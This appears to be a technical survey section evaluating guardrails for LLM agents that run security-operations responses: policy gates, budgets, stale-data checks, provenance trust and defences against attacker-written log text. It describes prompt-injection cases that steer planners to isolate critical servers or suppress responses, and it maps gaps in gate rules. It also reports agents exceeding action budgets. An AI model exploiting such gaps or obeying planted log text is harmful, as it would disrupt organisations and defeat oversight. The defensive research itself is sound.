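The computed answer is only as reliable as the numbers and attack graph behind it. *Structured but Fragile* (2026), which compares language models with an exact Stackelberg solver, rates each control's effectiveness and the confidence in that rating, then converts the two into a score from 0.1 for the best to 0.9 for the worst. A control with high effectiveness and low confidence scores 0.3, while one with medium effectiveness and high confidence scores 0.4. Someone had to choose that ordering, even though the solver is exact. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a language model also builds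 the attack graph from logs, and it can add loops even when the game's rules forbid them.

### The stability result

Prinos and colleagues use a Lyapunov function to prove that their system is stable. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from its desired state, and is constructed so that its value falls as the system settles. They show that the available policies can steer the system towards the desired state, that the defender can estimate the current state from incomplete sensor data, and that an attacker can push the system only a limited distance away from the desired state.

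The last part is called input-to-state stability. In its usual form, it means that

|*x*ₖ| ≤ *β*(|*x*₀|, *k*) + *γ*(*D*),

where |*x*ₖ| is the distance from the desired state after *k* rounds and *D* is the largest disturbance so far. The first term shrinks to zero over time. The second doesn't, and it grows with the disturbance. An active attacker can therefore keep the defence worse than intended, but only up to a limit.

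The researchers checked the proof in Lean 4, a program that verifies each logical step. This makes a mathematical error unlikely, but it can't show that the assumptions match a real network. The guarantee covers any planner and any attacker that choose from the system's catalogues, but not an attacker who uses an unlisted technique.

Horizon3's descriptions differ on this point. *Autonomous AI Cyber Defense You Can Trust in Production* states that defences improve in normal operation and remain "bounded under adversarial pressure", which matches the result. *Horizon3 Announces Breakthrough Research Making Autonomous AI Cyber Defense Safe to Deploy* (2026) claims "no risk of regression", which is more than a bound on the damage can support.

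### What the solver and the model contributed

Prinos and colleagues' stability claims held when they checked them on 282 attack graphs from real companies. In a separate test using recorded attack and defence data, Claude Sonnet 4 reduced the game value by 59% compared with a greedy rule. It reached the same game value in all 40 runs, across four randomness settings. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within the catalogue in another 40 runs but settled on worse defences.

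The 59% is a reduction in a calculated score, not in successful attacks on a live network. The identical results show that the system is consistent, but they don't show that it would do as well on other networks. The comparison with a greedy rule doesn't isolate the model's contribution. That would require comparing the system with software that always took the solver's best choice.

Horizon3 also reports that the system never proposed an action outside the catalogue in more than 420 deployments. Since the software enforces the catalogue, this mainly confirms that the restriction works. Haiku's results show that the defence can remain poor even when the system is stable and every choice is permitted.

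### A test on a commercial product

In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested an extended version with Microsoft Defender XDR on eight lab computers. Horizon3's automated attacker ran before and after the agents changed the settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small security model Foundation-Sec-8B each completed four trials.

The catalogue had 26 policies, and the agents could set most of them to block, log only or off. Each change had a cost, and the total for a round could not exceed a budget of 0.66. Switching a policy from off to block cost 0.33, and switching it from log only to block cost 0.20. Before deployment, software checked that the changes were in the catalogue, fit the budget and didn't increase the game value.

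The budget limits how much an agent can change at once, but it doesn't measure how much legitimate software a policy would break. Prinos and Brush note that Microsoft recommends logging a policy's effects for 30 days before using it to block. In all four trials, Sonnet used its entire first-round budget to move two policies straight from off to block. In one trial, Foundation-Sec-8B proposed only to turn off a protection that was already off. The proposal used none of the budget and passed all three checks, but it left the computers with no blocking policies.

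The real product also behaved differently from a solver's model. A rule against password theft fired 55 times, while the attacker tried to steal passwords 370 times. The paper attributes the firings mostly to harmless system activity in one place and entirely to it in another. In the invented example above, a rule like this would leave the real game value at 0.80 while the solver calculated 0.50.

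Rules chosen by the agents accounted for 1.8% of recorded blocks in Sonnet's trials and 0.7% in Foundation-Sec-8B's. Almost all the rest came from Defender's own automated response. These percentages understate the agents' contribution, because Defender records one rule event per process per hour but records every automated containment event. Even so, an organisation that looked only at the total number of blocks could easily credit the agents with blocks that came from Defender's automated response.

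The share of attack events that Defender prevented rose in three trials, fell in three and stayed the same in two. One of the increases, from 3.2% to 3.8%, came in the trial where the agent had switched nothing on. Defender's automated response also changed by itself, with containment events rising from 111 to 991 between two tests run two days apart with the same settings. The experiment shows that a better game value may not lead to a measurable improvement on a real product, but it doesn't prove that the agents' policies were useless, because Prinos and Brush designed it to test their evaluation method. No employees were using the lab's computers, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the new policies would have interrupted legitimate work.

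## Checking each action against operational rules

A policy gate can restrict which machines a planner acts on, as well as which actions it takes, whereas a catalogue restricts only the actions. The gate is ordinary software between the planner and the security products. It checks each proposed action against the organisation's records, then allows or blocks it. Agent-Lock, which Addington presented in February 2026, is one such gate.

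### From proposal to verdict

Agent-Lock keeps its picture of the organisation in seven registries:

| Registry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Assets | Each machine's owner and tier, from 0 (most critical) to 3 |
| Identities | Each account's role, such as administrator or service account |
| Time | Business hours, change freezes and maintenance windows |
| Change control | Approved changes, who approved them and what they permit |
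| Budgets | Limits on disruptive actions per machine or account in a given period |
| Topology | Connections that monitoring and login services depend on |
| Provenance | How far to trust each source of evidence |

To isolate the beaconing workstation, the planner submits the form described earlier. The software returns an error if the form doesn't match the schema, and otherwise looks up the machine's address in the asset registry. If the address belongs to an ordinary workstation, the rules about accounts, maintenance and evidence still apply. If the registry has no entry for the machine, Agent-Lock treats it as Tier-0.

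The gate returns one of three verdicts. "Allow" sends the command to the EDR product, "escalate" pages a person, and "block" returns an error to the planner. A log records each decision and the version of the rules in force. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes another SOC agent that also records the exact state of the network, which would help an engineer find out later whether a correct rule had used outdated information.

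Addington does not show a change-control rule, but one might apply to the earlier example of a planner killing a backup job. The gate would look up the busy server, find an open maintenance ticket, and block the command or send it to a person. Because break-ins aren't planned, a rule that refused every change without prior approval would also refuse most containment. An exception for emergencies would solve this only if the planner couldn't claim it by writing "high" in the form's risk field.

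A gate also has no effect on commands that bypass it on the way to a security product. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) therefore applies the same checks to built-in tools, command-line programs and outside connectors.

### The Tier-0 rule and its guarantee

Agent-Lock's central rule protects Tier-0 assets:

BLOCK ← (*a* ∈ *D*) ∧ (target(*a*) ∈ *T*₀).

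Here *a* is the proposed action, *D* is the set of disruptive actions, and *T*₀ is the set of assets the registry lists as Tier-0. The verdict is "block" if both conditions hold. Addington's examples of disruptive actions are isolating a host, shutting it down, revoking a user's access and changing an access control list, which determines who can reach what.

From this rule, Addington derives a guarantee that no executed action can disrupt a Tier-0 asset, even if an attacker has manipulated one log record. It rests on these assumptions:

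- The registry labels every Tier-0 asset correctly.
- The security products do exactly what the command specifies, with no side effects.
- The attacker can manipulate at most one log record per decision, and can't alter the registry or Agent-Lock's code.

A forged log may change what the planner proposes, but the gate still looks up the target in a registry that the attacker can't alter, and blocks the action. The proof doesn't need to limit the attacker to one log record, because even forging every log wouldn't change the registry.

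This proves only that no action from the set *D*, aimed at a machine labelled Tier-0, reaches the security products, which is less than the wording of the guarantee suggests. Whether that prevents disruption depends first on what *D* contains. Addington's examples leave out blocking an address and killing a process, although Agent-Lock's planner can do both. With only the listed examples in *D*, the rule would let a planner block the DNS server's address, much as in the earlier DNS-tunnel example, or kill the login service on a domain controller. Other rules might catch these actions, and an organisation could easily add them to *D*. The sample code is narrower still, covering only isolation and shutdown and returning "allow" for everything else, although Addington describes Agent-Lock as denying actions by default.

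### Cutting off what a Tier-0 asset needs

An action can also bring down a Tier-0 asset without targeting it. Suppose a domain controller runs as a virtual machine on a physical server that the registry lists as Tier-1. Isolating the server stops everyone's logins, but the Tier-0 rule doesn't apply because the action targets the Tier-1 server. The organisation could relabel everything its domain controllers need as Tier-0, but the gate would block attack containment across a large part of the network.

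*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) estimates the harm by following dependencies instead. Its setting is the repair of failed online services, but the method would carry over. The blast radius of an action *a* is

*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) · *p*(*s* | *a*),

where the sum covers every service *s* within a fixed number of steps of the target on a dependency map. *w*(*s*) is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p*(*s* | *a*) is the estimated chance that the action degrades it. If isolating the physical server had a 90% chance of degrading logins, with a weight of 0.8, and a 50% chance of degrading email, with a weight of 0.4, the score would be 0.72 + 0.20, or 0.92.

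Traffic is an imperfect guide to importance. A licence server may handle few requests even though other programs stop without it. The sum partly corrects for this by including those programs if they are within the step limit. The software labels a score as low, medium or high risk based on where it falls among 50 past incidents, so if all of those incidents were mild, a mild disruption could count as high risk.

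Agent-Lock has a reachability rule for the same problem. The rule uses a list of core endpoints for monitoring and identity, such as the servers that collect logs, the EDR management server and the login provider. The gate predicts how the proposed actions would change the network and blocks them if any core endpoint would lose its connection to the SOC's control systems. If the topology registry records where the domain controller runs, this rule would block isolating the physical server.

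However, the rule only checks whether the SOC can reach the domain controller. A change that cut off every office computer from the domain controller could pass. So could one that killed the login service, because the machine would stay connected to the network. To protect logins, the rule would also have to test whether an ordinary employee's computer could still log in.

### A compromised domain controller

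The Tier-0 rule makes no exception for a domain controller that an intruder already controls. According to Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025), intruders breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks. In more than 35% of cases, a domain controller is the main machine spreading the ransomware. These figures come from a vendor, but even much lower rates would make this situation common for a SOC.

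In one of Microsoft's cases, an intruder at a manufacturer used a stolen administrator account to log in to a domain controller, created two more administrator accounts, and tried to run ransomware. Microsoft Defender responded by containing the stolen account, one of the new accounts and the intruder's computer. The intruder returned with the other new account and began encrypting machines across the network from the domain controller. Defender then restricted that account and the domain controller, which blocked the encryption on the targeted devices that Defender protected.

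Agent-Lock would have blocked isolation of the domain controller at that point and returned an error to the planner. Nobody would have been paged, and the encryption would have continued. If Agent-Lock instead returned "escalate" for a Tier-0 asset that shows signs of compromise, it would still prevent automatic isolation but would also alert a person.

A less drastic action may make a ban unnecessary. *Automatic attack disruption* (Sharon, 2025) describes how Defender restricts only the network functions that an intruder is using on a domain controller, DNS server or similar machine, and keeps the machine's essential functions running. A gate could permit this partial containment as a separate action on Tier-0 assets and continue to block full isolation. Sharon gives no failure rate, so the organisation would still need to test the action on its own network.

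Microsoft's automatic full isolation is more limited. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that the feature, in preview in May 2026, is for employees' workstations and ends after a set time. Microsoft's precision threshold of 99% would allow up to one in a hundred isolations to be of a healthy machine. That error rate is tolerable for a workstation that reconnects automatically, but much less so for a domain controller.

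A critical-asset label can also be a reason to act sooner. Microsoft claims that such labels let Defender disrupt attacks on important machines several days earlier in 40% of the incidents where it intervened. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, but the logic is sound, because waiting for near-certainty does more damage when the machine under attack controls everyone's login.

### Steps that do harm together

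Suppose two firewalls connect an office to the server that collects its logs. Blocking traffic at either one is acceptable because the other still provides a route, but blocking both leaves the SOC unable to monitor the office. A gate that tests each action against the original network would allow both blocks, so Agent-Lock's reachability rule applies to the whole sequence.

A planner's action may also conflict with someone else's work. For example, the planner may isolate one of two DNS servers just after an engineer has taken the other offline for maintenance. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which concerns large computer networks rather than security, describes a system that checks whether enough spare capacity remains and whether other work in progress would make an action's effect worse.

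The order of actions also matters. Restoring a hacked computer from a clean backup may be right, but doing so before collecting evidence can destroy the record of what the intruder did. The rule checker in *SOCpilot* can insert the missing collection step before the restoration.

Agent-Lock also limits how many disruptive actions a planner can take in a short period. In Addington's example, the gate escalates if it counts more than three medium-risk actions in less than 60 seconds. This would interrupt a planner that suddenly began killing processes across the company. A slower planner could take one such action every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour, without triggering escalation. Addington illustrates the danger with an attacker who has the planner kill a monitoring program and then change an access control list. The count alone would miss this attack because it takes only two actions.

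The budget registry sets limits per machine and per account, which leaves a similar gap. A planner could isolate 200 workstations once each without exceeding a limit of one isolation per workstation. Preventing this requires an organisation-wide limit, preferably one that gives more weight to important machines.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) defines such a total. Each resource has a blast-radius score between 0 and 1, which the software deducts from a shared budget before an action on that resource runs. With a budget of 1, isolating eight workstations at 0.05 each would leave 0.6. The gate would then block isolation of a web proxy with a score of 0.7, though it would have allowed this as a first action. If the planner delegates work to another agent, the amount already used carries over to that agent. The paper's proof covers a chain in which each agent delegates to the next. Two agents working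 in parallel would need to share a counter, or each could use the remaining 0.6.

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) tested limits, called budgets, on how often five software agents could take certain actions while defending a simulated company network. For each 500-step episode, the budgets allowed 50 machine restorations, 20 firewall changes, and 10 restorations of machines with no visible sign of attack. Every system trained without budgets exceeded the restoration limit in every episode. One of these systems averaged 355.4 restorations, while a version trained to respect the budgets averaged 15.5 and exceeded the limit in 0.3% of episodes.

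These agents were trained by reinforcement learning and were not language models, and Silva chose the limits as a stress test. The result still shows how readily a defender overuses an effective action that carries no penalty, but the violation rate doesn't measure how many attacks the agents stopped. An attacker could also exploit a budget by triggering enough convincing alerts on unimportant machines to use it up before the real attack.

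### Acting on old information

Agent-Lock copies the asset inventory once an hour and caches each machine's tier for up to 60 minutes. If staff turn an ordinary server into a domain controller just after the 9:00 copy, the gate could cache the old tier at 9:59 and, unless the 10:00 copy clears the cache, keep using it until 10:59. For almost two hours after the change, the gate could therefore allow someone to isolate the new domain controller. The rule that treats unlisted machines as Tier-0 doesn't help, because this machine is listed with the wrong tier.

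That default has its own drawback because it forbids isolating any machine missing from the inventory. Sharon notes that intruders look for these machines because nobody monitors them. Defender handles such machines by containing their addresses.

The target can change as well as its label. Agent-Lock's sample form identifies a workstation by its network address, and many offices assign addresses temporarily. If the command waits for approval, the address may belong to a different computer by the time the command runs. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the general problem in agents, where one step checks the state of something and a later step relies on that state being unchanged.

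Checking again just before the action shortens the time in which conditions can change unnoticed, but doesn't eliminate it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) proposes such a check for agents that use web browsers, in which the software pauses if the page has changed. Not every change is a reason to stop, however. If a planner has proposed disabling a former employee's account, the system should stop if the record has been corrected to show that the person still works there, but not if someone has only added a note.

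*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of handling data that changes after an action has been checked. The tests ran on a PostgreSQL database and covered 16 operations, including disabling an account and replacing a stolen credential. In the main test, another program changed the data between the check and the action. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless.

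| Check | Unsafe actions, of all attempts | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Safe completions, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check, then action | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Act only if nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Act only if this record has not changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Act only if the required conditions still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Same, but with permission checked in another system | 9.1% | 0% | 74.4% |

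The middle three checks were safe because the database tested the condition and made the change in a single operation. Testing the conditions themselves also avoided needless refusals. The percentages depend on the researchers' mix of scenarios. When changes arrived at random times instead, the separate check allowed unsafe actions in at most 0.2% of attempts. This kind of late check may therefore be good enough against ordinary changes, but not against an intruder who can choose when a change happens.

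A SOC most closely matches the last row of the table. Its inventory, change tickets and EDR product are usually separate systems, so a gate can't check all of them and isolate a machine in one operation. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system carrying out the action should validate the permission itself. For the workstation, the EDR product would have to accept a command such as "isolate this device if it is still an ordinary workstation", with the device identified by a permanent number instead of an address.

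The condition check also failed on all five hazards that its rules didn't mention. In one case, the software deleted a file that another job had just started to use. As with the Tier-0 rule, a perfect record on the listed conditions is not evidence that the check can handle unlisted ones.

In the same test, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes when the software relied on the record's version number as the language model had copied it, and none did when the software used the number it had stored itself. When a refusal message reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases. When the message named the failed condition and its current value, they did so in 1.6%. Agent-Lock's error message is just "Blocked by policy", so adding the reason would be an easy improvement. The models in these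 tests were fairly small, and larger ones might retry less often.

### The 50-case test of Agent-Lock

Addington tested Agent-Lock with GPT-4 as the planner on 50 synthetic incidents, running each five times. The network traffic came from Bot-IoT, a public dataset of attacks by hijacked devices, and Addington placed it in invented alert records. Twenty cases were clear threats and 15 were harmless anomalies. The other 15 were traps, ten with prompt injections and five with forged logs that implicated the company's own machines.

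| Measure | GPT-4 alone | Form check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action on clear threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Violations on harmless anomalies | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violations on traps | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Valid actions refused | – | – | 6% |

A violation is a destructive or incorrect action that the system carried out. Requiring a well-formed proposal prevented few violations, so most of the reduction came from the rules. A separate test indicates that the provenance check in particular reduced violations in the injection cases. The rules also lowered the rate of correct actions on real threats by four percentage points. Agent-Lock's 94% success rate and 6% refusal rate on these threats add up to 100%, which suggests that its remaining failures were all refusals by the gate.

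If the runs are independent, zero violations in 75 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, at 95% confidence. But each case was run five times, and runs of the same case probably aren't independent. If all five always gave the same result, each group would effectively have only 15 observations, and the true rate could be as high as 18%. The reported percentages are also puzzling, since 14% and 22% of 75 runs are 10.5 and 16.5, and the number of runs must be whole.

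For harmless anomalies, any response that breaks the policy counts as a violation, so a gate that enforces the same policy will do well on that part of the measure almost automatically. The results also don't show which rule stopped which action. Only the five forged-log cases seem designed to provoke an attack on the company's own systems, so there is little evidence about the Tier-0 rule.

Addington tested only the checks on individual plans. The action budgets, the reachability rule and the gate's behaviour with an outdated inventory remain untested. Addington lists long sequences and outdated records among the next things to test.

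### Rule checks on real incidents

*SOCpilot* tested a simpler rule checker on 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each planned a response to every incident, once with the rules in the prompt and once without. Adding the rules reduced the share of GPT-5.2's plans that broke a rule from 54% to 47%, but raised Claude's from 36% to 87%. The researchers don't establish why, but this is a good reason to enforce rules in software as well as explain them to the planner.

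The checker removed 466 actions that lacked approval, including 431 computer restorations and 35 isolations. It removed no step that the human analysts had also taken. The researchers had no approval logs, so they inferred approval from the analysts' recorded work. The 431 restorations and 35 isolations exactly match the numbers that only the models had proposed, so "unapproved" seems to have meant that the analyst hadn't done the same thing. Removing those actions therefore could not have reduced the overlap with the analysts' work, and the test can't show how many of the 35 isolations a supervisor would have approved.

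## Keeping attacker-written text from steering the response

Operational rules limit the damage a misled planner can do, but they don't stop an attacker from misleading it. Much of the evidence of an attack is text the attacker wrote, so a planner that ignored all of it would have little left to investigate.

### How the text reaches the planner

Web servers log the page addresses visitors request, mail servers log subject lines, and EDR products log the names of new files, and outsiders can choose all of this text. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes the same problem in cloud storage, where whoever uploads a file picks the name that appears in the log. Decoys, which defenders set up to attract intruders, increase this exposure if intruders can write to them, because defenders intend to read whatever intruders leave there.

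*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that an attacker can plant text with almost no effort. One web request can carry both the attack and a message for the language model that will read the log, and the server stores both.

In the workstation case, planted text might identify the company's web proxy as the source of the infection, and a planner that acted on it would isolate the proxy and disconnect the whole office. Other text might describe the beaconing as approved activity, so that the planner took no action. A policy gate can block the command to isolate the proxy, but it can't prevent the second error because the planner proposes no command for it to check.

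### What planted text did in tests

Barnes sorts the planted text in OpenSec's scenarios into obvious commands, contextualised text that fits the incident, and complex text that uses several steps or languages. The table gives the violation rate for each type.

| Model | Obvious | Contextualised | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 25% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7% | 15% | 5% |
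| DeepSeek 3.2 | 5% | 15% | 10% |

Contextualised text was the most effective type for every model, at 15% to 25%. The paper doesn't give the number of episodes for each type, so the differences between models may be due to chance.

A violation occurs when the planner calls a tool using a detail, such as a domain name, that appeared only in the planted text. The published definition may count too much, because it doesn't exempt searches, and searching the logs for a suspicious domain is sensible investigation. It also misses cases where planted text causes the planner not to act, because the planner then makes no such call. Barnes trained a small model with a 2-point penalty for each violation, and it still had a violation rate of 37.5%.

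Canale tested whether planted text could make a model dismiss an attack by comparing each simulated attack with a copy that contained no such text. When instruction-like strings filled every field the attacker could write, flash-lite dismissed one attack that it had kept open without them, and kept open three that it had dismissed without them. Gemini 4 dismissed none because of the strings and became more likely to call the activity malicious. About 10% of verdicts changed for unrelated reasons, so the strings may not have caused flash-lite's few changes. Canale calls fixed strings a weak test, and the low rates for obvious commands in OpenSec support this. A vendor that tests only crude instructions will probably overestimate how safe its planner is.

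### Screening text before the planner reads it

Koutidis and colleagues put a screening layer in front of their planner. In this layer, a language model reads each input and decides whether it contains an instruction or only describes an attack. The layer caught 94.5% of 200 hostile inputs, while the same model without the layer recognised 25% when asked to classify them. The second test measured only whether the model recognised hostile inputs, so it doesn't show that a planner would have obeyed the other 75%.

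The researchers took the hostile inputs from public collections of prompts written to make language models misbehave and wrapped them in log formats. These inputs therefore provide little evidence about text written to redirect a security response.

The layer wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. These were ordinary system logs, however, and real attack evidence is much harder to tell from planted text because it often contains commands and strange encodings. When the layer blocks an input, it returns a standard refusal and the planner never receives the input. A mistaken block could therefore leave a real attack unanswered unless the system also alerts a person.

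Screening raised the median processing time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Using a smaller model to decide which inputs needed full screening cut this to 0.18 seconds, but the share of hostile inputs caught fell to 58%. A simple text filter caught all 50 inputs that the researchers had disguised, but they had designed the filter to reverse those disguises.

A detector of planted instructions also can't establish whether a log entry is true. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repair faults in online services. Misleading entries steered the agents towards a harmful repair in 90% of 180 trials. The best of three existing detectors flagged 15% of the misleading text, and the other two flagged none.

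### Marking fields as data

A designer can instead leave the text in place, put labels around each field, and tell the model that the contents are evidence, not instructions. Pandey and Bhujang tested this with GPT-4o-mini on synthetic security logs, using four kinds of planted text. They counted an injection as successful if the model overlooked the attack, played it down or advised against acting.

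| Defence | Classifying logs | Summarising incidents | Recommending a response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Fields marked as data | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Fields marked, suspicious phrases removed | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Fields marked, answers limited to a fixed set | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

Marking helped more against some kinds of attacker-written text than others. When the model recommended a response, marking reduced the success rate of one kind from 34% to 11%, but of another only from 39% to 37%. The difference is hard to see in the averages because they include kinds of text that almost never worked.

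The high rates for summaries matter even for planners that never write them, because many systems condense logs before the planner reads them, and the planner can't respond to an attack that the summary leaves out. In its summaries, the model rarely called an attack harmless outright and more often omitted or softened the evidence, so a monitor that looked only for a "harmless" verdict would miss most of the successful injections.

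Pandey and Bhujang didn't test phrase removal and fixed answers together, so the table doesn't show whether combining them would work better. The rates cover only malicious logs, so they don't measure how often a defence made the model overreact to harmless ones. They also don't measure how much real evidence the phrase filter removed.

### How much evidence sanitising removes

Pasquini and colleagues measured that drawback for a stricter defence, AIOpsShield, which removes all text written by outsiders. Before deployment, the software sends harmless marker text through every part of the service that outsiders can reach, then searches the logs for the marker to learn which fields they can write. Once deployed, it replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12" before the agent reads them. People can still read the original logs.

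When the researchers repeated their attacks with this defence in place, none succeeded. The defence depends on finding every field that outsiders can write to, and Pasquini and colleagues recommend that people check the automatically generated templates.

To test whether AIOpsShield removes evidence an agent needs, they had an agent attempt 12 fault-repair tasks with no attack under way, three times each with AIOpsShield and three times each without it. It succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 of 36 without it. This is encouraging but imprecise, because if the runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval includes a drop in success rate as large as about 26 percentage points. The agent also failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks couldn't reveal any loss.

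The bigger difficulty is that the faults, a wrongly configured port and a missing database user, can be diagnosed without reading anything an outsider wrote, but in an intrusion the outsider's text may be the main evidence. In a DNS tunnel, for example, the names that the infected computer looks up contain the smuggled data. If software replaced each name with a label, the planner could count the lookups but couldn't recognise encoded data in them. AIOpsShield always gives the same value the same label, so some evidence would survive, such as repeated login attempts on one account.

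A SOC could run ordinary detectors on the original text and give the planner only a fixed description, such as "lookup names resemble encoded data". The planner could not then identify anything the detectors had missed, although doing so is one of the reasons for using a planner.

Agentra's structured incident record works partly in this way. Patel and colleagues list suppressing containment and triggering over-broad responses among an attacker's goals. Their Moderator screens retrieved material, but they did not test it against adversarial retrieval. In their published algorithm, the planner also receives the incident record without it passing through the Moderator, so any attacker-written text copied into the record would reach the planner unscreened.

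### Requiring trusted evidence before a disruptive action

Agent-Lock has a further defence for when planted text gets past the filters. The gate allows a high-impact action only if the evidence behind it comes from a sufficiently trusted source. Addington tracks trust separately for each combination of source and field, so a web server's record of the time of a request can have a higher score than the User-Agent text in the same entry. After an action, the score changes according to

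*τ*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *η*)*τ*ₜ + *η* · *y*ₜ,

where *τ* is the trust score from 0 to 1, *η* is the learning rate, and *y* is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. With a score of 0.80 and a learning rate of 0.10, a bad outcome gives 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0, or 0.72. A good outcome would have raised the score to 0.82.

Suppose the threshold is 0.75 (the paper gives no value). One bad outcome would stop the planner from isolating the beaconing workstation on this source's evidence, even if the evidence was correct. Two good outcomes would bring the score back above the threshold, to 0.77. But Agent-Lock updates trust only after carrying out an action, and it would now be blocking disruptive actions that rely on this source. The source could regain trust only through milder actions or a manual reset. Addington's sample code blocks an action when trust is too low. Escalating the action to a person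 instead would leave a chance of containing the attack.

The paper doesn't say who labels the outcomes. A good outcome depends on both whether the evidence was correct and whether the action was safe. If the EDR product correctly reports beaconing but the planner isolates the proxy, a single "bad" label would reduce trust in the EDR product even though the planner made the mistake. Analysts could judge the evidence and the action separately, but they may not know the answer for days. An automatic rule that counted an action as good unless someone complained would reward needless containment of machines that nobody was using.

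Past usefulness is a poor reason to trust a field that outsiders can write. User-Agent text might help identify many real attacks and so receive a high trust score, but the next attacker could still put anything there. A permanent cap on the trust score of such fields would prevent them from being trusted too much, though a person would then have to decide how to handle some attacks visible only in those fields.

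The trust threshold doesn't protect against suppression, because it applies only to proposed actions. Pandey and Bhujang recommend a matching requirement for inaction, under which a model would have to cite explicit evidence that software can check before advising against a response. For the workstation, this evidence might be a record showing that an approved update program made the connections. Many harmless alerts have no such record, so the requirement would probably send more of them to analysts.

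### The provenance test

Addington ran the ten prompt-injection cases with and without the provenance check. With the check, none succeeded, because the planner's evidence came from a low-trust User-Agent field. Without it, eight succeeded, because the gate received a correctly formed action and approved it. With only ten cases, the true success rate of injections against the check could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

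The eight successes are hard to reconcile with the main test, in which GPT-4 with no gate had a violation rate of 22%, or about three of 15 cases, even though those cases included the same ten injections. Taken at face value, the two results mean that Agent-Lock without its provenance check did worse than no gate.

The counting method may explain this, since the main test ran each case five times. If the smaller test counted an injection as successful when it worked in any of five runs, a 27.5% chance in each run would produce about eight successes in ten cases (1 − 0.725⁵ is 0.80). At the same per-run rate, injections alone would give a violation rate of about 18% across all 75 runs in the main test, and a few violations in the five forged-log cases would bring it to 22%. The paper doesn't state how it counted, so this is only a guess.

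The test therefore doesn't show how much the provenance check improves on an unguarded planner. Addington also doesn't report how many valid actions the check blocked by itself.

### Protecting what the system remembers

Planted text can have a lasting effect if a system stores its conclusions and reuses them. CyberLLM, the vehicle-protection system described earlier, guards against tampering by signing its records of past incidents. The software computes a code for each record from the contents and a secret key. Before using a record in a decision, the software checks the code and confirms which component wrote the record. If an intruder edited the record without the key, the code would no longer match.

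CyberLLM measures the similarity between two incidents by dividing the number of detection rules that fired in both by the number that fired in either. If a past incident triggered four rules and the current one triggered only three of those, the similarity is 0.75. A past incident can raise the response level only if its similarity is above 0.5.

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered a record since it was signed, but the record may have been wrong from the start. If planted text led the system to shut down a healthy component, and the system recorded the response as successful, it would sign that record like any other. Because past cases can raise the response level but never lower it, the false record could cause needless shutdowns in later incidents but couldn't directly suppress a response.

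Signing each record separately also doesn't reveal that a record is missing. Agentra's audit log links each batch of records to the previous batch, which makes a deletion detectable. Petrovic and colleagues did not test how well CyberLLM's memory withstands poisoning. Requiring an analyst to confirm each incident before it could influence later ones would keep out some false records that signatures can't catch, but the system would learn more slowly.

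## Human approval and graded authority

Analysts sometimes confirm what a system stores in memory, but more often they approve actions before the system runs them. If every action needed approval, the planner could only recommend actions, so designers usually grade them by the damage a mistake would do. The least harmful run automatically, others need approval, and a few are forbidden. For example, Agentra rejects any action outside its catalogue, and Agent-Lock blocks disruptive actions against Tier-0 assets.

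### Scoring an action

Patel and colleagues give each action in a plan a risk score,

Risk(*a*) = *f*(*κ*(*a*), *β*(*a*), *ρ*(*a*)),

where *κ* is the importance of the asset, *β* is the blast radius and *ρ* is reversibility. Fixed thresholds then place the action in one of three authorisation tiers, called "advise", "approve" and "senior approve". If the action doesn't have the authorisation its tier requires, the software holds it.

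An analyst has approved the whole plan by this point, so nothing in Agentra runs without a person's consent. Patel and colleagues don't give the function *f* or explain what "advise" permits. "Advise" may mean that the earlier approval is enough for the action to run, or that the system only recommends the action.

The choice of *f* can change who decides. In this invented example, each factor gets a mark from 1 to 5, with 5 the most worrying:

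| Action | Asset importance | Blast radius | Difficulty of undoing | Sum | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Isolate one laptop | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Wipe one laptop | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Disable an administrator's account | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 5 |

If *f* added the marks and senior approval began at 9, wiping the laptop would need only ordinary approval, because its low marks would offset its high mark for being irreversible. If *f* instead took the highest mark and senior approval began at 5, wiping the laptop would also need a senior analyst's approval.

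None of the three factors measures the strength of the evidence. Isolating a laptop because of a verified EDR alert gets the same score as isolating it on a hunch. The score also leaves out the harm of waiting.

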